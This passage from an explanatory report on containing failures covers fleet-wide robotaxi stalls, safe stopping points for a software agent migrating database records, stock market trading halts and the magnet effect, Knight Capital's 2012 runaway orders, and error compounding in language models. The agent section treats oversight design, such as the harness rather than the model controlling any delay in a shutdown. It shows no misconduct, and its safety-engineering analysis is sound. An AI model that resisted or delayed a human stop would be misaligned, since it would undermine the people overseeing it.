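If the column is right, the flaw was in what triggered the stop. A car that stops when it loses its connection blocks one lane, but a cloud failure disconnects every car at once, so a rule written for a single car stops the whole fleet. A draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle such a failure with their onboard systems instead of relying on remote help. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service for four months and restarted it in August in the outer districts.

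California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. Faster answers shorten each stoppage. Companies must also report cars that get stuck in traffic, and whether several got stuck at once. The state's only formal sanctions used to be suspending or revoking a company's permit, but it can now limit the size of a fleet, which limits how many cars can fail together.

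None of this helps if the car can't move, since a car with a flat battery can't follow an order to leave the area. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July.

### Where can a software agent stop safely?

Ending a software agent's program takes an instant, unlike stopping a car, but it can leave the agent's work in a dangerous state. Suppose someone kills an agent while it is moving a company's 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each record, the agent writes a copy to the new database, checks it, and deletes the original. This takes one second per record, and the record is in both databases for 0.2 seconds of that time. The company's billing program still reads only the old database, so it can't find the records the agent has already moved.

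| When the agent dies | What it leaves behind | Safe to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first write | All 10,000 records in the old database | Yes |
| After a copy, before the deletion | One record in both databases, the rest split between them | No |
| Between records, after 4,000 | 4,000 records in the new database, 6,000 in the old | No, because 4,000 customers get no bill |
| After the last deletion | All 10,000 records in the new database | Yes, once the billing program reads it |

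The job takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, and killing it at almost any point leaves the customer records split between the databases. There is also a one in five chance that killing it leaves a duplicate record. If the agent deleted each original before writing the copy, a kill between those two steps could lose the record altogether.

A better design copies all the records and leaves the old database unchanged. Once the harness has checked the copies, it changes the one setting that determines which database the billing program reads. This change can't be left half done, so the agent can stop safely at almost any point in the job. The company has the complete old database until the switch and a complete new one afterward, when it can delete the old records at any time. To make restarting safe as well, the agent can file each copy under the customer's number, so that copying a record again overwrites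 the first copy instead of creating a duplicate.

This design needs space for two full sets of records. It also has to handle address changes made during the copying, either by blocking changes for a few minutes before the switch or by logging them and applying them to both databases. Another method, called two-phase commit, requires each database to guarantee that it can complete a change before either does. But if the program coordinating them crashes after they give that guarantee, the databases may have to keep the records locked until it recovers. The data is still correct, but nobody can edit it, much as the Waymo cars were undamaged but in the way.

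The harness can also delay a stop slightly. When someone presses the off switch, the harness can block new tasks, let the agent finish the current record, and kill the agent after five seconds if the record is still unfinished. The harness, not the model, should control this delay, since the person may be stopping the agent because the model has gone wrong. The harness should let the agent finish only steps that a designer has marked as safe to finish, because five more seconds could be the worst option if the agent has just started to delete the wrong database.

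Stopping several agents at once can cause the same trouble as stopping a fleet of cars. If 50 agents are moving records one at a time in the original way and a tripwire kills them all, they leave about 10 duplicates on average, and staff have to sort out 50 unfinished jobs at once. Pausing the agents to ask for human approval instead can create a queue like Waymo's. It is safer to let each agent reach its own stopping point and to restart them a few at a time.

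## Do trading halts calm markets or speed up the fall?

A stock exchange can stop trading instantly, but shareholders who can't sell are still exposed to whatever happens next. Exchanges accept this risk because some price falls prompt more selling, which pushes prices down further, and a pause may interrupt that cycle.

### How a fall feeds on itself

If a company loses a big contract, its shares drop to a price that reflects the loss, and the fall ends there. But a fall can continue if it makes people sell, for example because they bought shares with borrowed money. Suppose an investor owns $100 of shares, half of it paid for with a loan from a broker who won't lend more than half of what the shares are worth. If the price falls 10%, the shares are worth $90 and the $50 loan is too large. She has to sell $10 of shares, a ninth of what she owns, to repay part of the loan, which leaves her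 with $80 of shares and a loan of $40.

Stop orders act faster because they trigger a sale automatically when the price drops to a chosen level. Investors often choose similar levels, so one batch of sales can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. Firms called market makers usually stand ready to buy from anyone who wants to sell quickly, but they may withdraw at the same time if prices are moving faster than they can explain.

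Together these reactions determine the loop gain. Suppose each 1% fall forces investors to sell $2 billion of shares, and it takes $4 billion of selling to push the market down 1%. The gain is then 0.5, and bad news that justifies a 1% fall ends up causing a 2% fall. If enough buyers withdraw that $1.6 billion of selling pushes the market down 1%, the gain rises to 1.25 and each round of selling is bigger than the last. A halt can't undo the bad news, but it can lower the gain if buyers return during the pause, or raise it if the pause makes shareholders more anxious to sell.

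### From the 1987 crash to today's rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Many big funds were using portfolio insurance, a technique in which a program sold stock index futures (contracts that track an index) as the market fell. This could protect one fund, but many funds selling at once drove prices down further. A presidential task force concluded that an overwhelmed market stops anyway, because systems fail and buyers run out, and that it is better to plan the halts in advance.

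The exchanges introduced the first trading halts in 1988. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. These were falls of 12% and 19% at the time, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared for the SEC, the US securities regulator. The triggers stayed the same as the Dow rose, so by July 1996 a 250-point drop was only 4.5%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but these were still too low.

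The first halt came at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes. That set off the second halt, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had run out. Many in the industry suspected that the halts had added to the selling, because the two triggers were close together and the second would end the day's trading.

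In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the triggers at 10%, 20% and 30%. They lowered them after the crash of May 2010. The present rules measure the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from its close on the previous day:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect on US trading in shares and options |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stops for 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Stops for another 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
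| 20% | Stops for the rest of the day, at any time |

A separate system, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents each share from trading outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands limit sudden moves in a share's price, but they don't protect a firm like Knight Capital from bad orders sent by its own software.

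Even the 20% rule limits only one day's fall. The next day's limit is measured from the lower closing price, so three 20% falls in a row would cut the index almost in half. Halts therefore slow a crash, as a rate limit slows an agent, but they don't bound the total loss.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

Shortly after 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, American share prices began to plunge. By 2:45 the Dow was down about 9%, and within minutes it had recovered most of the sudden drop. Newspapers called it the flash crash. No market-wide halt took place, because the first trigger was a 10% fall, and that trigger applied only until 2:30 p.m. After that, only a 20% fall would have stopped trading.

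The selling was heaviest in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades on CME, a Chicago exchange. Regulators later reported that a large fund had started using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program set its pace by how much others were trading, regardless of price. When fast-trading firms began passing contracts among themselves, the volume rose and the program sold faster.

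At about 2:45 the E-mini had dropped 5% so quickly that a safeguard on CME's computers paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

A five-second pause is long for trading software, though too short for a person to read a news report. Buyers could place orders without the price moving away from them, and no new fact about the economy justified the low price. This fits the idea that the pause lowered the loop gain, but a single case can't prove it because the price might have turned then anyway.

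The pause also covered only one contract, and thousands of stocks kept trading. About 86% of securities fell less than 10% from their price at 2:40. The rest fell further, and some traded for one cent. Market makers had to quote a price at all times, so they had left offers to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real buyers were gone, automatic sell orders reached those offers. The SEC later banned such placeholder quotes and approved pauses for individual stocks, which the price bands then replaced.

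### China withdraws its halts after four days

China's regulator introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016, after sharp price swings in 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the first day of the new rules, the index fell 5% in the afternoon and trading stopped. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit both triggers again, and the market closed 30 minutes after it opened, including the 15-minute first halt. The regulator suspended the rules the same day.

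The two triggers were only two percentage points apart. During the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell knew that another small fall would keep them from selling until the next day, so they had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The American triggers in 1997 were less than three percentage points apart, and the second halt also came soon after the first. The gaps between the current American triggers are six and seven percentage points.

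In 2016 a subcommittee of SEC advisers on market quality recommended moving the first American trigger back to a 10% fall, citing signs that selling in China had intensified as prices neared a 7% fall. But Chinese shares had also crashed in 2015, without any market-wide halts, and nobody can say how far they would have fallen in January 2016 without the halts.

### Why a halt can pull prices towards it

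Traders know what triggers a trading halt and can act before it happens. This can cause the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt makes the halt more likely. Electric current doesn't rise in anticipation of a fuse, but any limit on people or AI agents can have the same problem if they can anticipate it.

One explanation, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed in 1994, is that people who need to trade that day bring their trades forward, so selling bunches up when there are fewer buyers. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), gives another explanation, which doesn't require anyone to panic.

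Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is reasonable while the market is open, because an optimist can control the debt by selling a few shares each time the price falls. During a halt, the optimist can't sell, and if the shares lost enough value before trading resumed, the loan would exceed everything the optimist owned.

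In the model, each investor's satisfaction is the logarithm of their final wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of losing everything. Optimists therefore have to pay off their loans before the halt begins. To do this, they must sell shares to the pessimists, who buy only at a price they think is fair.

Without halts, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Suppose optimists value a share at $100, pessimists value it at $90, and optimists own 80% of the wealth. The price is then about $98. At the moment of a halt, only the pessimists' valuation counts, so the price has to drop $8, to $90, without any bad news about the company. If each group owns half the wealth, the price starts at about $95 and drops only $5. The effect is therefore strongest when pessimists own little of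 the wealth, which Chen, Petukhov and Wang call surprising.

Investors know this drop is coming and sell beforehand, so the discount grows as the price nears the trigger. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price by more than it would in a market without halts. This makes prices more volatile and large falls more likely than large rises.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the prospect of a halt has no effect at the previous day's closing price, but takes 3 percentage points off the price by the time it reaches a 7% trigger. News that justifies a fall of only 4% is then enough to stop the market. If news moves the price at random through the day, the chance that it justifies a fall of at least b percent at some point is roughly

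2Φ(−b/σ)

where σ is the typical size of a day's move (its standard deviation) and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. On turbulent days, with σ at 3%, the results are:

| Trigger | Chance of a halt with no discount | Chance with a 3-point discount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 7% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2% |

A lower trigger stops the market more often, and the discount makes this much worse. A regulator using price records from before the halts existed would expect a 5% trigger to stop trading on one turbulent day in ten, but in this example it would do so on one in two. The 2017 draft warns that regulators may therefore choose limits that are far too tight.

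In the model, halts make very large daily swings rarer but medium-sized ones more common. The model leaves out most of the problems halts are meant to fix, such as jammed computers, chains of stop orders, and a lack of buyers at a fair price. The researchers chose this starting point to measure the harm halts do. In the published version, halts can leave investors worse off overall by stopping them from sharing risk, or better off by stopping irrational speculation.

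### Testing for the magnet effect

Market-wide halts are so rare that they provide little data, so Chen and colleagues used records of E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest trigger for a halt at each moment. Vereckey summarises the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. As the market got closer to the trigger, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The rise in volatility accelerated close to the trigger.

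The acceleration matters because a market that has already fallen 5% is usually volatile with or without halts, so a general rise in volatility would prove little. But there are few observations close to the trigger. Between the introduction of the price bands and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell by at least 6% within a day only five times, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. The most important evidence in the test therefore comes from the same ten days that the exchanges used to reach the opposite conclusion.

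Those were the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Fear of the virus, along with a collapse in oil prices, set off the 7% halt four times:

| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

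On 16 March the market opened at 9:30 and traded for one second before the halt. Most of the shares in the index had not yet started trading on their main exchange.

The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index kept falling after each halt and then reversed at various levels, none close to 7%. On 16 March the index stopped falling before reaching the 13% trigger. On 11 March it fell 6.07% and recovered without triggering a halt. The group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. In most cases, more shares then hit the upper edge of their price bands than the lower edge.

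The group's members came from the exchanges and from FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Its advisers worked at large investment and trading firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Jane Street. The exchanges had written the rules, and the group recommended making them permanent. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade association, also found no magnet effect in its own study. These studies came from people with a stake in the answer, so their reasoning needs a close look, though their figures may well be right.

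After looking closely, the SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, and it made the rules permanent in March 2022. But it considered the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. Share prices are normally most volatile just after the market opens and settle during the morning. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so prices would probably have calmed anyway, and there was almost no trading before the halt to compare with. Some shares became more volatile after trading resumed, though the SEC didn't attribute that to the halts either.

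Both sides can be right about the data because they looked at different parts of the fall. Chen and colleagues studied how prices behave on the way to the trigger, while the exchanges looked at where prices ended up. A market can fall faster as it approaches the 7% trigger and then keep falling because the news is bad. A day when the fall stops at 6% doesn't disprove the magnet effect either, because the effect only makes a halt more likely. A real test would require comparing the same day with and without the prospect of a halt, which is impossible.

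The length of a halt also matters. In the model, the market stays closed until the end of the period, which is closer to China's 7% rule or the American 20% rule than to a 15-minute pause. Investors have much less to fear from being unable to trade for 15 minutes than from being unable to trade overnight. The American 20% halt has never happened, and the working group drew no conclusion about it. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs in the data that the market had stopped working in March 2020, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, the four halts were unnecessary, but they may also have been harmless, as the exchanges believe.

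### South Korea's year of halts

South Korea has two kinds of halt. A fall of more than 8% in KOSPI, its main share index, stops all trading in the index's shares for 20 minutes. A milder halt, called a sidecar, starts when futures on the 200 largest shares move at least 5% and stay there for a minute (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). For the next five minutes, the exchange blocks program trading, meaning orders that computers send for whole baskets of shares, but only in the direction the market is moving. Individual investors can still trade shares, and futures trading continues. The sidecar is meant to stop a sudden move in futures from spreading to the shares.

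The exchange used the KOSPI sidecar 26 times in 2008, during the global financial crisis. In 2026 it used the sidecar 43 times by 30 July. By 25 November the count was 62, more than the 60 of the previous 24 years combined, according to 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). That is more than one a week. Some followed sharp rises. On 28 October the exchange blocked programs from buying after strong profits at the chipmaker SK hynix, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

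Full halts have also become common. The halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), although 문 (2026), in *4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카*, counted nine by then. The tenth came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Technology shares had tumbled in New York overnight because investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of AI data centres.

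On 28 and 29 July, a sidecar failed to stop the fall, and the exchange had to halt the whole market later in the day. Critics told Lee that investors rush to sell before a sidecar begins (the magnet effect) and that blocked orders pile up and all enter the market when it ends. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, thought the falls were an inevitable correction after prices had risen too far, in which case no pause could have prevented them.

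The number of sidecars shows that the trigger is no longer limited to emergencies. A 5% move is extraordinary when a typical day's move is 1%, but if the typical move is 3%, the formula above gives a 5% fall on about one day in ten, even without a magnet effect. The number doesn't settle whether halts calm markets or speed up the fall, because a volatile market produces more sidecars either way.

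In July, 박 (2026) reported in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* that experts wanted the exchange to overhaul or abolish the sidecar. The exchange rejected abolition for now, saying the sidecar is meant to keep shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares. Doubts about whether it still works continued in September (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). On 23 November, the trigger was still a 5% move lasting one minute (The Korea Times, 2026, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*).

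### Choosing the trigger, the length and the kind of pause

Chen mainly advises setting the trigger according to how much a market normally moves. China's regulator instead chose a tighter limit than the United States, even though China's market was more volatile. A trigger that adjusts automatically to recent volatility would avoid Korea's problem, but if a crash builds over several weeks, the limit keeps widening and may be too wide when the worst day comes.

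He also suggests looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone. The E-mini safeguard of 2010 came closer to this than the market-wide rules did, because it responded to the speed of the fall. A 3% drop in a few seconds with hardly any buyers might need a halt, even though a 7% drop over several hours of heavy but orderly trading may not. But "disorderly" trading is harder to define in advance than a 7% drop, and investors need to know the rules.

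Exchanges can restrict trading without stopping it completely. When a major share in Hong Kong moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed band. Investors can still sell if they find a buyer inside the band, and others can see what the share is worth. The United States had its own version of the sidecar from 1988 but dropped it in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. The country now relies on bands and full halts. But a band may not remove the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and Wang expect price limits to have similar effects to a full halt, because an investor still can't sell if the fair price is below the band.

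The best length for a halt depends on its purpose. Software can replace missing orders in seconds, but people need longer to find out whether a rumour is true. The first-level halt in American markets shrank from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996 and 15 minutes in 2012, as exchanges got better at handling large numbers of orders. A shorter halt also locks investors in for less time, which should weaken the magnet effect. A halt can last longer than the rule suggests. In March 2020 some S&P 500 shares took up to 15 minutes more to reopen.

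A halt on one exchange can also push selling onto another, so all of them need to stop together. In March 2020 the American stock exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, but the futures exchange CME did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff joined a conference call with the stock exchanges and stopped futures trading manually about a minute later, after some 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came through too late.

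The futures also had a tighter limit than the shares. Overnight they could fall no more than 5%, and they had reached that limit before three of the four halts. Investors who wanted to sell at a lower price had to wait for the stock market to open. CME has since raised the overnight limit to 7% to match the first market-wide trigger. After a halt, it now also reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that investors have a price to refer to.

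All these markets depend on a single number, the S&P 500. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates it at three separate sites, but in 2021 there was no fully independent backup, so a shared error could have caused a false halt or prevented a real one. The company said it would arrange for a separate organisation to calculate the index as well. The exchanges must now take part in regular tests of the system and send the SEC a report within six months of any halt. They must also review the rules after any fall of more than 5%, whether or not trading stops.

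## How did one trading firm's software lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

A market-wide halt responds to a falling index, so it can't stop one firm whose software is sending unintended orders. In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, both for its customers and for itself. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes step by step what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

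### Old code on one server

Knight used a program called SMARS to fill customers' orders. For each one, SMARS sent smaller orders, called child orders, to the exchanges until it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anything started it.

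Nothing switched Power Peg on for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

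When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

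Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned, and it had to buy those shares back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The positions eventually cost Knight over $460 million.

### Warnings that stopped nothing

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending automated emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before 9:30. The missed server had caused them too, though they concerned a separate group of orders meant for trading before the open. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

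Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held, among other things, trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and stopping it. The account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

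Staff were watching a monitor called PMON, which showed positions after trades happened. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but PMON wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, and nothing blocked an order when the account went over its limit.

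Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an emergency, including when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad software release, but customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, and they now started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

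One safeguard between SMARS and the market stopped any child order from being priced more than 9.5% beyond the best price available when the customer's order reached SMARS. But it didn't limit the number of orders, and it didn't cover orders that Knight received before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders.

### How much a working limit would have saved

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. With some simplifying assumptions, the harm formula from the first section gives an estimate of what different safeguards would have done. Suppose the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace and each dollar of them cost Knight the same amount, which was about 7 cents because the positions totaled $6.65 billion. Suppose also that each child order led to one trade, at an average cost of $115.

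| Safeguard | When it stops the trading | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| What Knight had | After 45 minutes | $460 million |
| Alert within 5 seconds, then staff take 2 minutes to disconnect SMARS | After 2 minutes 5 seconds | $21 million |
| Enforced limit of $100 million on the unwanted positions | After 41 seconds | $7 million |
| At most 100 child orders per customer order | Separately for each order | $2.4 million |
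| Enforced limit of $2 million on the 33 Account | In under a second | $140,000 |

The pace wasn't really steady, because removing the new code made the problem worse. That affects the times in the table and the loss in the second row, but not the losses under the position limits, which depend on the size of the position rather than how quickly it grew. Those losses are probably too high, since a smaller position would have moved prices less.

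These estimates assume that Knight counts each order as soon as it sends it. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these didn't count orders that hadn't traded yet. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. If the check on the 33 Account ran five seconds late, the position would reach about $14 million and the loss about $1 million.

The limit of 100 child orders is invented, and even with it the total loss would grow with the number of customer orders. A better check would compare the shares leaving SMARS with the shares each customer had ordered. It would have stopped each order as soon as it was complete, leaving almost no unwanted shares. The SEC listed such a comparison among the controls Knight lacked. Power Peg's counter had once done the same job, which is a reason to put the check in separate software, where a change to the trading code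 can't disable it.

PMON could only shorten the time before somebody reacted, and the loss still depended on what that person did next. A limit that every order has to pass caps the loss even if nobody is watching. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic limits that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a set amount.

Enforcing the $2 million limit on the 33 Account might have interrupted ordinary business on a busy day, because the account also held other kinds of positions. Nothing enforced the limit, so Knight never had to find out whether it was realistic.

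### What the rules require

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. A broker that can send orders directly to an exchange must have controls designed to block two kinds of order:

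- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others

The broker must check orders for mistakes, either one by one or over a short period. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule. According to the order, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send bad orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty,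 in its first case under the rule. The trading loss was far larger and had already given Knight a much stronger reason to fix its controls.

The European Union's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK has kept in its own law, requires a firm to automatically block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and to limit the number of messages it sends to an exchange. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, which addresses the gap in Knight's position limits. A person appointed by senior management must review any significant software change before it goes live.

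The regulation's best-known requirement is "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange at once. This wouldn't have been enough at Knight, because cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and Knight's loss came from more than 4 million of those. Somebody also has to decide to use the switch, and Knight's staff spent most of an hour trying to understand the problem. The regulation also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the trading program itself without disrupting the market.

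A less famous provision comes closer to what Knight needed. Firms must count how many times an automated strategy has run, and after a preset number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This hard cap works without anyone diagnosing the fault. The regulation also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem, but the table shows how much a firm could still lose while people respond.

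Exchanges provide a second line of defence. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to run their own checks before accepting orders. The per-second limit only slows a faulty program.

### Do firms' limits hold today?

ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, coordinated a check of firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices were "not always robust". The briefing covers software that splits large orders into smaller ones, so a program like SMARS would count as algorithmic trading.

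ESMA's briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who can then send the order anyway. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to get around it by changing the limit or splitting the order. European firms must have hard blocks. A block that a trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. It works as another monitor, because the outcome still depends on a person's reaction. The briefing isn't binding, but the regulation it interprets is.

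American inspectors have found several reasons why a firm's limits can fail to protect it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists brokers that set their thresholds at unreasonable levels, and others that left certain types of order out of their price checks. Some raised a limit temporarily without making sure it returned to its earlier value. Others relied on several separate controls without checking the total across them.

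Knight's price limit had failed to cover orders for the opening auction. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a similar gap at a broker whose price check didn't apply to orders that clients had amended electronically. The broker also had no system for reviewing cases where traders overrode soft blocks. It paid $85,000 to settle with the exchange Nasdaq Texas, or $225,000 including a similar case.

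Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed 10 firms that trade with their own money. It found both good practice and room for improvement, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). On 2 November 2026, the FCA put algorithmic trading controls first among the resilience topics in its *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026). Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (2026) reports that the FCA had identified failures at banks that led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions.

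None of these findings shows how often limits fail. Inspectors look for weaknesses, and a limit that works blocks an order, which rarely makes the news. The findings do show that, 14 years after Knight, some firms still end up with positions they never meant to take, and that having a limit on paper is weak evidence that it will work.

FINRA advises brokers to test regularly whether their hard blocks trigger when an order crosses the threshold. Such a test can catch a broken block, but not the absence of one. Knight had confirmed that its existing controls worked, but most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS, and the extra orders originated inside SMARS.

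## In theory, must the errors of a learned system compound?

Knight's fault was a piece of old code that somebody could have deleted, but a learned system such as a neural network usually has no faulty line to delete. Even a good one is wrong some of the time, and a long task gives it many chances to be wrong. How much these mistakes matter depends on what happens after each one.

### The argument from multiplication

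A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that this dooms such models. If each token has a probability p of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

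(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula gives the chance that no step goes wrong, which equals the chance of a correct result only if no error is ever repaired. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) likewise accepts the algebra and treats repair as a question for experiments.

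LeCun's definition of p partly allows for a model correcting its own mistakes. If the model can still take a mistake back, the answer hasn't yet left the set of correct ones, so p should be the rate of mistakes the model can't take back. That rate may be far lower than its overall rate of mistakes. If the model makes one mistake it can't take back per 100,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 99% of the time.

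The formula also uses the same p for every token. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, another version of the slide includes the assumption that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. The chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, but with the number of key tokens, which is usually higher in longer tasks.

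Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which this happens because errors stay in the text. The chance of failure at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the chance at the first step and c is the fraction by which earlier errors raise it at each later step. If q is 1% and c is 5%, the chance reaches about 11% by step 50. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

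### Adding repair

A slightly better model lets a run recover. Suppose that after each step the run is either on track or in error. It goes from on track to error with probability p, and back again with probability r. If x(t) is the chance of being in error after step t, then

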